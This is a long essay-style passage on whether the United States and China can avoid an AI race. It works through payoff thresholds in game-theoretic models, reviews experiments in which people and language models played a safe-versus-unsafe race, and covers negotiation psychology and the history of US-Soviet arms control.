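In RAND's model, a careful country that wins the race still suffers the shared harm, c, if its rival cut corners. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the danger depends instead on whether the winner was careful, so a state can make the world safer by being careful and still winning. The state may therefore have a reason to hold back even when its rival races.

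A safe win is worth 1 in this model. A safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a loss of control is worth −C to both states. If W is 1 and C is 2, losing control is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it. A state that pauses and wins is completely safe, but one that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, so its safety level s is 0.85. Racing also makes a state faster, but the extra speed is less likely to decide who wins when the uncertainty in the contest, σ, is higher.

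Let q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let b be (1 − s)/σ. The state keeps to a mutual pause if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−b)) × q − 1,

and it pauses even though its rival races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^b − 1) × q − 1.

For two equal states, q is 0.5. With σ at 0.1, b is 1.5, and racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If W is 1, a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each state and racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). These are equal when C is 1.59. If the rival races, a state that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning, so C has to be much higher, at 8.86, before pausing is worthwhile. (The first number resembles the 1.6 in RAND's example by coincidence. RAND's c is an expected loss, while C is the full cost of a catastrophe that may not happen.)

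| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | C needed to keep a mutual pause | C needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 3.93 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

A smaller winner's advantage (W) lowers both thresholds, so doubts about whether a lead would last or bring dominance matter. If W is below about 0.39, two equal states would keep to a mutual pause even if losing control were no worse than a total defeat. More uncertainty (σ) also helps sustain a pause, because when σ is 0.2, a state that races alone raises its chance of winning to only 68%.

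The paper divides the possible races into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, which requires a gap in capability, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

The formulas give these boundaries for W = 1 and σ = 0.1:

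| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | None | Above 8.86 |
| 73% | C below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | None | Above 4.31 |
| 88% | C below 1.35 | None | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

These figures only partly support the paper's claim that near-equals are the most tempted to race. A large lead shrinks the range in which both states race, but a modest lead widens it, because the laggard has more reason to cut corners and the leader cannot yet safely ignore it. The range in which preemption occurs is widest when the leader has about a 79% chance of winning. If the United States has a modest lead over China, a mutual pause may therefore be harder to arrange than between equals.

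Here the laggard is the obstacle, whereas in the earlier calculation of pure rivalry the leader refused to pause. In that case the leader's advantage compounded, so it gained from every extra month of racing. Here the leader only needs to finish first, so it gains little by cutting corners.

The word "pause" is also misleading, because in the model a state that pauses can still win and somebody always builds superintelligence. The equations fit careful development better than a moratorium under which nobody builds it. The 15% risk comes from surveys of experts. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. These are opinions about AI in general and don't measure how much danger racing adds. If the risk is 5%, the thresholds for equal states become 2.93 and 5.16. Cheating on a mutual pause is then more tempting, because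 it is less dangerous, but pausing alone is less of a disadvantage, because a racer that cuts fewer corners gains less speed.

### A danger that grows as safety falls behind

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two profit-maximising firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk generally rises as the gap widens.

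Suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10% a year. If both "pace", meaning they advance only as fast as safety research, their profits grow by about 5% a year. Each firm therefore gains about 5 percentage points more a year when both race than when both pace. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up half of its own 20%, or 10 percentage points a year.

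These two numbers separate the low, middle and high levels of danger in the model, if for simplicity the yearly chance of disaster is the same however far the firms get ahead of safety research:

| Chance of disaster per year while ahead of safety research | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing only |

In the middle range, the firms are in much the same position as the hunters in a stag hunt. Both would prefer to slow down together, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Above 10%, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing, because slowing down removes the danger until the rival catches up. RAND's model has no such range, because one racer is enough to cause the full shared loss in that model.

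Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety research moved at 80% of the firms' top speed, the boundaries would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. Closer rivalry also lowers the first boundary. If each firm's progress hurt its rival almost as much as it helped the firm itself, racing together would bring almost no extra profit, so even a small danger could sustain pacing.

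Whether firms race also depends on how far ahead of safety research they start. A leader that is only a little ahead may stop and wait for it to catch up, but one that is far ahead would have to give up years of growth while the danger continued, so it keeps racing. Two rivals that could once have agreed to wait may later find that waiting is no longer worth it to either.

### Hidden progress

Companies usually have more capable systems in their laboratories than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by letting a firm see its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm that races secretly can build a lead during the delay, which it keeps after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

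Firms race when the danger is low and can pace when it is high, no matter how long it takes them to see each other's progress. In the middle range, the outcome depends on that delay. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 15% a year, firms can keep pacing at a 7.5% yearly chance of disaster if progress stays hidden for no more than about six years. The limit falls to about two years at 6% and about one year at 5.5%. Two rivals must therefore be able to watch each other closely if they think the danger is only slightly above the minimum needed for a deal.

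Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by giving an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, access to their unreleased systems. Governments would find this harder because an army can benefit from a system it never shows anyone, whereas a company has to release a model to profit from it.

Governments would also calculate differently from the firms in the model, which count only their own lost profits. A government that counted its citizens' deaths as well would have reason to slow down at a lower chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms, too, would slow down more readily if they counted social losses.

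### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in a simplified race and paid them according to the results. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played the role of a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

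Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

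Two players who are always Safe expect 50 points from the prize and nine from the rounds, or 59 each. Two players who are always Unsafe expect 50 + 18 = 68 before any setback. Joint Unsafe play therefore pays less than joint Safe play once the maximum risk exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13%. For players who must choose between always Safe and always Unsafe, the full set of zones is as follows:

| Maximum risk | Game | Group in this range |
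|---|---|---|
| Below 13.2% | Deadlock | 10% |
| 13.2% to 51.5% | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 51.5% to 92.1% | Stag hunt | 60% and 90% |
| Above 92.1% | Safe is better whatever the rival does | None |

The players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as the original model predicted.

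Both groups were in the stag hunt range, but the lack of difference between them is still surprising. In a single choice between always Safe and always Unsafe, a player facing a maximum risk of 60% should choose Safe if the rival is more than 68% likely to do the same. At a maximum risk of 90%, a 3% chance is enough. When Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which successful strategies spread, Unsafe play dropped almost to zero at the highest risk. They could match the real players' choices only by adding a lot of random behaviour to the simulation.

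Part of the explanation may be that players could mix the two choices. Someone who played Unsafe in one round out of nine faced a setback risk of only 10%, even in the most dangerous group. The extra half-step from that round would beat an opponent who was always Safe. A government might reason the same way if it believed a short burst of racing could win most of the prize at a fraction of the risk.

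The opponent's behaviour predicted players' choices much better than the level of risk did. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both had played Safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned either analysis in advance.

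Still, the results fit the fear that one side's recklessness spreads to the other. They are much weaker evidence about shared danger, because only the winner could suffer a setback, whereas in a race with shared danger a loss of control harms everyone. An experiment closer to the dispute over AI would make both players lose their earnings if either caused a disaster, and would include a group in the prisoner's dilemma range.

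### The same race played by language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player race to seven language models and recorded 60 sequences of play for each. Over the first five rounds, the models differed from one another far more than the human groups had:

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
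| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but this doesn't mean it played like a person. Pham and colleagues sorted all the sequences into 11 common patterns and found that the human players used all 11, while most of the models used only a few. Claude Opus 5, for example, used only two, each starting with a round in which both players were Safe.

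Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding more companies had no consistent effect. In races with three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time.

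Some models may not follow the game well enough for their choices to be informative. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. Stronger models may do much better. But anyone who uses language models to simulate a race between governments should first check that the models can follow it, then vary the wording to see whether the result holds. Otherwise, whether a race looks safe or reckless could depend on which model ran the simulation.

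### What one would have to measure

The models show that different zones exist, but not which one the United States and China are in. The modelers choose the size of the prize and the danger, and usually assume that both players agree on them. RAND's version also assumes that AGI is certain to arrive, that the two countries are equally likely to win if they move at the same pace, and that each acts as a single decision-maker.

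RAND's threshold is still a useful guide to what matters. If racing adds some probability of catastrophe, the temptation to cheat disappears when that added probability multiplied by the catastrophe's severity exceeds 0.5 − x. Severity here is the harm from the catastrophe divided by the difference in value between finishing first and second. The table gives the severity required.

| Careful country's chance of beating a racer (x) | Racing adds 1% risk | Racing adds 5% risk | Racing adds 15% risk |
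|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 20 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 2.7 |

The chance that a careful country still wins may be the easiest of these to estimate. AI companies could record how many weeks each safety measure adds to a model's development and compare the total with the gap between them and their rivals. A leader that is seven months ahead could spend two months on careful testing and stay ahead, but it would lose its lead if the testing took a year, unless its rival did the same.

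The added risk is much harder to measure, because nobody can run the race many times and count how often it ends in catastrophe. Researchers could measure warning signs instead. For example, they could give several teams different amounts of time to test the same model and compare how many dangerous behaviours each team misses. If teams with half the time miss only a few more, the case for slowing down is weaker than its supporters think. A large difference would be better evidence than a survey of opinion, though it would not translate directly into a probability of catastrophe.

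The advantage of finishing first rather than second depends partly on how quickly the second country can copy the first. Past gaps between American and Chinese models give some evidence of that speed. The advantage also depends on what a government could do with its lead before the other catches up, and military exercises could test some of the claims about drones, submarines and missile defences. Outside evaluators could measure how far companies' unreleased systems are ahead of their public ones, and so how much secret progress a deal would have to withstand.

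No experiment can settle how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing to a rival. Someone who thinks domination by the rival would be nearly as bad as extinction will put the ratio close to 1, while someone who cares about all future generations may put it in the thousands. With a 5% added risk and a 30% chance for the careful country, the first person faces a prisoner's dilemma and the second a stag hunt, even if they agree on every measurement.

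## Whether leaders' beliefs decide the outcome

Whether a government races or holds back depends on what its leaders believe about the payoffs. Those beliefs can differ widely, because nobody has measured how dangerous a race would be. In RAND's model, both countries have the same estimate of the danger. Abraham and colleagues suggest that future work should let perceptions differ, which would change each country's expected payoffs and so its choices. Their existing model can already be used to work out how those choices would change.

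### Two leaders who disagree about the danger

In the earlier example, the winner of the race gets 10, the other country gets 2, and a country that holds back alone has a 30% chance of winning. Before counting any danger, accelerating is worth 1.6 more than holding back, whatever the rival does. Suppose a worried leader believes the shared loss c is 3, a calmer leader believes it is 1, and an unworried leader believes it is 0.

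| Leader | Both hold back | Accelerates alone | Holds back alone | Both accelerate | Gain from an enforceable deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried (c = 3) | 6 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Calmer (c = 1) | 6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 5 | 1 |
| Unworried (c = 0) | 6 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 6 | 0 |

If the worried leader faces the calmer one, the calmer leader accelerates, because that is better whatever the rival does. The worried leader would hold back if the rival did too, but expects this rival to accelerate. In that case, accelerating gives the worried leader a payoff of 3, compared with 1.4 for holding back, so both accelerate. Both would nevertheless accept a binding deal to hold back. Only the calmer leader would need the threat of a penalty to comply, because the worried leader would rather hold back if the other does.

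The worried leader has the weaker bargaining position. In Fearon's model, the side with less to lose holds out longer, and here the calmer leader loses only 1 by refusing. That leader could demand concessions worth almost 3 to the other side, such as looser export controls. Leaders who expect this have a reason to play down their fears, which makes it harder for two worried leaders to find out that they agree.

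An unworried leader expects a payoff of 6 with or without a treaty, and so has no reason to sign one. President Trump's talk of winning fits this belief, though slogans are poor evidence of what he privately thinks. A worried rival could still pay the unworried leader not to race. A payment of 1 would leave the worried leader with 5 instead of 3 and the unworried leader with 7 instead of 6. But the unworried leader would gain 1.6 by taking the money and racing in secret, so the payment would have to depend on inspections.

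Two worried leaders can also race if they misjudge each other. When c is 3, holding back is better only if the rival is more than 53% likely to do the same. If each leader thinks there is an even chance that the other is the calmer type, both accelerate. This is why Abraham and colleagues want agreements to rest on "common knowledge" of the risks, meaning that each government knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

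Leaders can also disagree about how much finishing first is worth. A leader who thinks it is worth 20 gains 3.6 from accelerating alone, before counting the danger, and would break a deal even if c were 3.

How far ahead a leader looks can matter as much. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, a player who thinks only about the current round sees a deadlock and no reason to cooperate. But over a whole race with a maximum setback risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe can expect to earn more than twice as much as two who always choose Unsafe. Two people who both understand the rules can therefore disagree about which game they are in because one looks further ahead.

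### Assuming that the pie is fixed

In 1979, when the United States was debating SALT, the talks with the Soviet Union on limiting nuclear missiles, Congressman Floyd Spence argued that the Russians would accept a treaty only if it was in their interests, in which case "it cannot be in our best interest". If he was right, the Soviet Union would refuse any treaty that was good for the United States, so a leader who believes this has no reason to open talks.

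Malhotra and Ginges (2010), in *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, use Spence's remark to introduce the fixed-pie belief, the assumption that the two sides' interests are directly opposed. This belief is an error only when their interests are not directly opposed. *Zero sum mindset and its discontents* (2021) argues that people who see a situation as zero-sum view the other players differently, doubt that success can be shared, and choose different strategies.

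The best-known evidence comes from negotiation exercises in which the experimenters set the payoffs, so they know what each side could have gained. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found two errors. Some negotiators wrongly assumed that both sides had the same priorities, and missed chances to trade. Others failed to notice an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing, and a substantial number settled for something else. People who made one error were no more likely to make the other. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 such experiments and found that negotiators missed shared interests about half the time. About a fifth of the time, they agreed on an outcome that was worse for both sides than another they could easily have had.

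Something similar could happen in talks on AI. Suppose both governments want a hotline for AI accidents, but each assumes the other does not. Each might offer to drop the hotline in return for something else, and they could end up without one.

Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2000), in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, note that most negotiators expect competition even when they share many interests, and so conceal how much they would concede. In their experiment, people rejected more offers from a partner whose lies had been revealed than similar offers from an honest one. Hiding priorities can therefore prevent a good trade now and make later ones harder.

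A wrong belief at the start doesn't have to spoil the talks. A second paper by Thompson and Hastie, *Judgment tasks and biases* (1990), found that novices could still do well if they discovered their mistake early. Negotiators who learned what the other side wanted within the first five minutes did better than those who learned it later. This is encouraging for governments that talk, but it doesn't help a government that stays away because it thinks there is nothing to discuss.

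### Denying that a trade helps both sides

People can deny mutual gain even when they have no stake in the deal. In *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2018) had 86 people rate how much better or worse off each party was after twelve everyday exchanges, such as buying a shirt for $30 or trading soy sauce for vinegar. Everyone in the stories traded willingly, so an economist would expect both parties to gain, but 88% of participants rated at least one exchange as having no net benefit.

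That figure makes the belief sound more common than it was. On average, participants saw no net benefit in fewer than four of the twelve exchanges. The results varied a lot with the kind of exchange:

| Kind of exchange | Share rated as having no net benefit |
|---|---|
| Buying a service | 16% |
| Buying goods | 23% |
| Swapping goods | 53% |

Participants often thought that buyers lost and sellers gained, as if money were worth more than what it buys. *Win–Win Denial* (2021), the longer version of the study, reports that when a man bought a Toyota for $33,000, 52% thought both sides gained, while 40% thought only the dealer did. Participants often thought neither side gained from a swap, where no money changes hands. Arms control is also a swap, in which each side trades its restraint for the other's, so voters may find its benefits unusually hard to see.

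When Johnson and colleagues gave new groups of participants a simple reason for each exchange, the share who saw at least one exchange with no net benefit fell sharply, to about 40%. It fell just as far when the reason was empty, for example that Sally bought the shirt because she wanted it. The groups being compared were recruited for separate studies, so differences between them may explain some of the drop. Still, the belief seems weakly held, at least about ordinary purchases like shirts. People may hold it more firmly when the other party is an enemy.

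### When the rival makes the offer

In *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991), Ross and Stillinger describe an experiment from the last years of the Cold War. The experimenters asked American pedestrians about a plan for both superpowers to make drastic cuts in their nuclear weapons, and varied who they said had proposed it. When the plan supposedly came from President Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. That fell to 80% when it supposedly came from unnamed policy analysts, and to 44% when it supposedly came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Ross and Stillinger call this reactive devaluation, thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it.

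Some of this suspicion may be sensible. Suppose a leader can't tell what a proposal would do, and thinks it equally likely to help both sides, only the leader's own side, or only the rival. If the effects on the leader's side are +2, +2 and −2 respectively, the proposal is worth about 0.7 on average. If the rival supports it, the leader can rule out the case where only the leader's side gains, and the average falls to 0. But once the leader's experts have established that the proposal helps both sides, it is worth 2 whoever wrote it. The pedestrians had no experts to consult, so their answers don't show how much of the drop was an error.

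An Israeli study comes closer to isolating the error. In *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) showed Israeli Jews a peace plan that their own government had written. Participants rated it lower when they thought Palestinians had written it. Hawkish Israeli Jews also thought a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people, while doves did not. The study also examined whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who wrote them. An AI treaty would contain many terms open to such differences in interpretation, such as "frontier model" or "adequate safeguards".

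*Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) describes reactive devaluation as putting negotiators in a paradoxical position. Talks fail without concessions, but each side values a concession less because the other side offered it. Amodei's slowdown plan met a similar difficulty in 2026, when critics in Beijing and in the West each thought it favoured the other side, although both objections had some basis in the plan's terms.

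Malhotra and Ginges found a case in which the enemy's approval did little to reduce support for a peace plan. In 2006 they surveyed 450 Israelis by telephone about the Geneva Accords, a plan for a two-state solution that unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations had negotiated. They asked people to imagine the results of two recent polls, then asked whether they would vote for the plan. The table leaves out the groups that were told no information was available from one or both polls.

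| Imagined polls | Most Palestinians support it | Most Palestinians oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Most Israelis support it | 59% would vote for it | 54% |
| Most Israelis oppose it | 36% | 52% |

Overall, Palestinian support made no significant difference. Malhotra and Ginges think that people wanted a deal both sides would carry out, and so preferred one that both sides liked or disliked equally. Support was 55% when opinion on the two sides matched and 46% when it didn't, a difference just short of statistical significance. The bottom row of the table also fits reactive devaluation, because Palestinian approval seems to have hurt the plan when most Israelis disliked it. The imagined polls were a weak test because they changed people's beliefs only slightly. People who had heard that most Palestinians supported the plan averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale of agreement that this was true, and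 people who had heard the opposite averaged 3.0.

The Geneva Accords also differed from the other proposals in that people from both sides wrote them. Each side may be less suspicious of a joint draft than of a rival's offer. Mnookin (1993), in *Why Negotiations Fail*, lists reactive devaluation as one of four barriers to agreement and suggests that neutral third parties could help overcome them. For instance, a mediator might propose an idea that neither government could accept from the other.

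### How suspicion can confirm itself

Even a negotiator who judges an offer fairly can misjudge the person making it. *Misperceiving Negotiation Counterparts* finds that how people bargain depends heavily on their situation, such as whether they have another buyer waiting, but that the other side mostly attributes their behaviour to personality. Someone with a strong alternative bargains hard and so seems disagreeable. The other side then responds to this supposed personality, and may provoke the behaviour it expected.

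Governments can make the same mistake. China is short of advanced chips, so any Chinese government would probably demand looser export controls as part of an AI deal. If American officials took the demand as proof of bad faith and tightened the controls, China would have more reason to hide its research, and that secrecy would seem to confirm the officials' suspicions. The Cold War may offer an example. According to History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?*, the American nuclear build-up of the early 1980s led the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, to conclude that only "the invincible might of the Soviet armed forces" could keep the peace.

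Negotiators also differ in what they want from a bargain. Kertzer and Rathbun (2015), in *Fair Is Fair*, combined a laboratory bargaining experiment with archival research on diplomacy between Britain, France and Germany after the First World War. They distinguished "proselfs", who care about their own gain, from "prosocials", who also care about fairness and the other side's gain. Prosocials in a strong position exploited it less, which helps explain why some pairs reached a deal and others did not. But prosocials who faced a consistently selfish partner began to bargain selfishly too. So one leader's goodwill may not last long against a rival who sees the negotiation only as a contest.

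Rathbun's *Diplomacy's Value* (2014) distinguishes three diplomatic styles: coercive bargaining, reasoned dialogue and pragmatic statecraft. Rathbun traces these styles to the psychology of leaders and their parties, and applies the idea to Europe in the 1920s and to Israeli-Palestinian talks since the 1990s. Some combinations of styles produced agreements on problems that had looked hopeless, while others prevented agreements that had seemed within reach. If Rathbun is right, an election can change the chances of a treaty even when the balance of power stays the same. But voters often replace a government because circumstances have changed, which can make it hard to separate the effect of a new style from the effect of the new circumstances.

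### Beliefs as a record of circumstances

The strongest objection is that beliefs may mostly reflect the situation people are in. For *Belief in a Zero-Sum Game as a Social Axiom*, Różycka-Tran, Boski and Wojciszke (2015) asked 6,138 people in 37 countries whether one person's success generally comes at other people's expense, and found stronger agreement in poorer countries. This makes sense if people in a stagnant economy often see others get ahead at their expense, but a comparison between countries can't show whether poverty causes the belief or the belief hinders growth.

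Chinoy, Nunn, Sequeira and Stantcheva surveyed 20,400 US residents about their beliefs and family histories for *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences* (2023). People thought in less zero-sum terms if their families had moved up economically over the generations, or if they had immigrant ancestors or lived among more immigrants. They thought in more zero-sum terms if their ancestors had lived under slavery, in which one group really did gain at another's expense. This suggests that zero-sum beliefs reflect circumstances, but partly those of a person's parents or grandparents. A leader who grew up amid shortage or invasion could apply a zero-sum belief that was accurate then to a problem it doesn't fit.

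People also see some issues as zero-sum but not others. *The politics of zero-sum thinking* finds that American liberals are more inclined to see economic inequality as zero-sum, while conservatives are more inclined to see challenges to the social order that way. The paper opens with Bernie Sanders describing a war by billionaires on working families and Donald Trump saying that Mexican immigrants take American jobs. A leader's views on trade or immigration therefore do not reliably predict how that leader will think about a danger to everyone.

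Opinion can also shift when the military situation appears to change. The *1986 Chicago Council Survey* found that the American public and its leaders both believed the United States had restored a favourable military balance. Support for higher defence spending was falling, while support for arms control continued. If people become more willing to make agreements as they feel safer, the balance of power may affect policy by changing their beliefs, in which case those beliefs are not an independent cause.

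The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* shows how circumstances alone could determine whether a state races. The state that is ahead can pause while the one behind races, even though both take the same view of the danger. The two leaders would change their behaviour if their countries changed places, though an observer might call the first cooperative and the second a zero-sum thinker.

Zero-sum beliefs are also sometimes correct. If c is really 0, the unworried leader is right that a treaty offers nothing. A worried leader who pays a rival 1 to hold back has wasted it, and might have paid up to 3. If c is really 3, the unworried leader gives up 3 by refusing to sign. Either mistake could lose a leader 3 in this example, so teaching leaders to expect mutual gain helps only if the gain exists.

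### From students and voters to heads of state

Most of these experiments used students, pedestrians or survey respondents. To check how much this matters, Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, collected 162 treatments tested on both political elites and ordinary citizens. Kertzer concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences in how the two groups decide, and that many differences in their attitudes come from traits such as age, sex and education.

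Experienced negotiators may even be harder to satisfy. LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014), in *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, recruited 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or strategy. They played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. The leaders were more likely to reject low offers than students or the general public were, and those with more experience made higher demands. In real talks, this could be a sensible way to build a reputation for toughness. It could also prevent a treaty that would benefit both sides but give one of them a small share of the gains.

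Neither study includes a sitting president deciding on a treaty. Heads of state have intelligence services and months to examine an offer, which should reduce errors from ignorance. They also have rivals at home and officials who disagree. After Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in January 1986, Reagan's administration debated for more than a month before answering only the first part of the proposal, according to the National Security Archive. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how a leader will first react to an offer than of what a government will finally do.

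Public opinion can also follow a leader's endorsement. In December 1987, after Reagan and Gorbachev had reported progress on a treaty to halve their long-range nuclear weapons, a poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Americans Look More Favorably on Soviets* found that only about a quarter of Americans had an opinion on the treaty, but those who did favoured it by about three to one. That was a much warmer response than the pedestrians gave to a plan that carried only Gorbachev's name.

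### Rivals who sign and worried leaders who race

A leader who sees a rivalry may still favor a treaty, because under the earlier formula for relative gains, any state that puts some weight on its own gain will accept an equal split. A competitive leader may also see a treaty as a way to win. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations spoke of making nuclear war less likely while seeking terms that would preserve American advantages. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) instead gives more credit to Reagan's empathy and willingness to learn than to his suspicions. Historians with access to the records disagree about what Reagan wanted, so outsiders should be careful about inferring leaders' beliefs from the deals they seek. *The Purposes of Arms Control* warns that scholars often take the mere existence of talks as evidence that states have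 become more cooperative.

The reverse also happens. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI even though they acknowledge that it could cause a global catastrophe. Investment theory normally predicts that great uncertainty makes people wait. Tan explains the haste as a race in which each side acts early to keep the other from getting there first. The governments' stated fears could still be sincere, since the worried leader in the example also accelerates when expecting a rival to race. Persuading leaders of the danger would then be necessary for a treaty but not enough.

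A change in a leader's beliefs also matters only if it crosses a threshold. If the calmer leader's estimate of c rose from 1 to 1.5, that leader would still prefer to accelerate whatever the rival did. If it rose to 2, the leader would hold back, but only when fairly confident that the rival would too. A campaign to warn officials could therefore change many minds without changing policy. It could also appear to fail for years, then succeed when one more piece of evidence moves a leader's estimate past the threshold.

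### Separating cause from reflection

The most direct test is to see whether policy changes when the leader changes but the circumstances don't. Accidents and illness come closer to providing such cases than elections do. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders' deaths in office and found that individual leaders affect economic growth, especially in autocracies. Researchers could also ask whether an unexpected change of leader makes a country more or less likely to open arms talks. If it does, and the direction depends on what the new leader wrote or said before taking office, beliefs are probably a cause. If policy stays the same, circumstances are the better explanation. Unexpected changes of leader are rare among nuclear powers, so researchers would probably have to include smaller rivals.

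Another test is whether a leader came to expect mutual gain before or after the balance of power changed. Private diaries and minutes can show this better than speeches, since a leader who wants better terms has reason to sound uninterested.

Experiments with officials could test AI agreements directly. Researchers could give several hundred serving or former officials the same draft agreement and the same facts about chips and inspections, but randomly attribute the draft to Washington, Beijing or a joint team. They could separately vary the evidence about the danger. If only the evidence changed the officials' votes, better information would be the way to improve a treaty's chances. If the attribution still affected votes after the officials had studied the terms in detail, a treaty's chances would also depend on who proposed it. Pairs of officials could then negotiate with fixed payoffs,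 which would show whether a change in belief lasts when the other side bargains hard.

Such experiments cannot reproduce the pressure on a head of state, so the evidence has to come from history. The closest case to a change of leader with the arsenals left in place is March 1985, when Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union.

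## What US-Soviet arms control shows

When Gorbachev took office, the United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating about nuclear weapons for almost 40 years. They had failed completely in 1946, and had later signed several treaties that left most of the arms race unrestricted. Less than three years after he took office, the two governments agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. The earlier negotiations help separate what Gorbachev changed from what rivals could agree on without him.

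### The Baruch Plan and the test ban

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its envoy Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control every dangerous nuclear activity. The authority's inspectors could go anywhere, and no great power could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only once this system was working. The Soviet envoy, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy the bombs, then work out how to check on one another.

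Without a deal, the United States would keep its monopoly until another country built a bomb, which many American officials expected to take a long time. Stalin already had a crash programme under way. Baruch's plan would have stopped it and let inspectors into the Soviet Union while the Americans still had their weapons. Even after the United States disarmed, only the Americans would have had experience of building a bomb. Gromyko's plan would have removed the American advantage before the Americans could check on the Soviet Union. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

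The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the nearest precedent for Aschenbrenner's hope that the leader in AI could set the rules. The Soviet Union, which was behind, preferred to catch up. A plan for both sides to give up their advantages in small, matching steps might have done better. But Stalin probably wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered, so 1946 is the most likely of these cases to have been a real deadlock.

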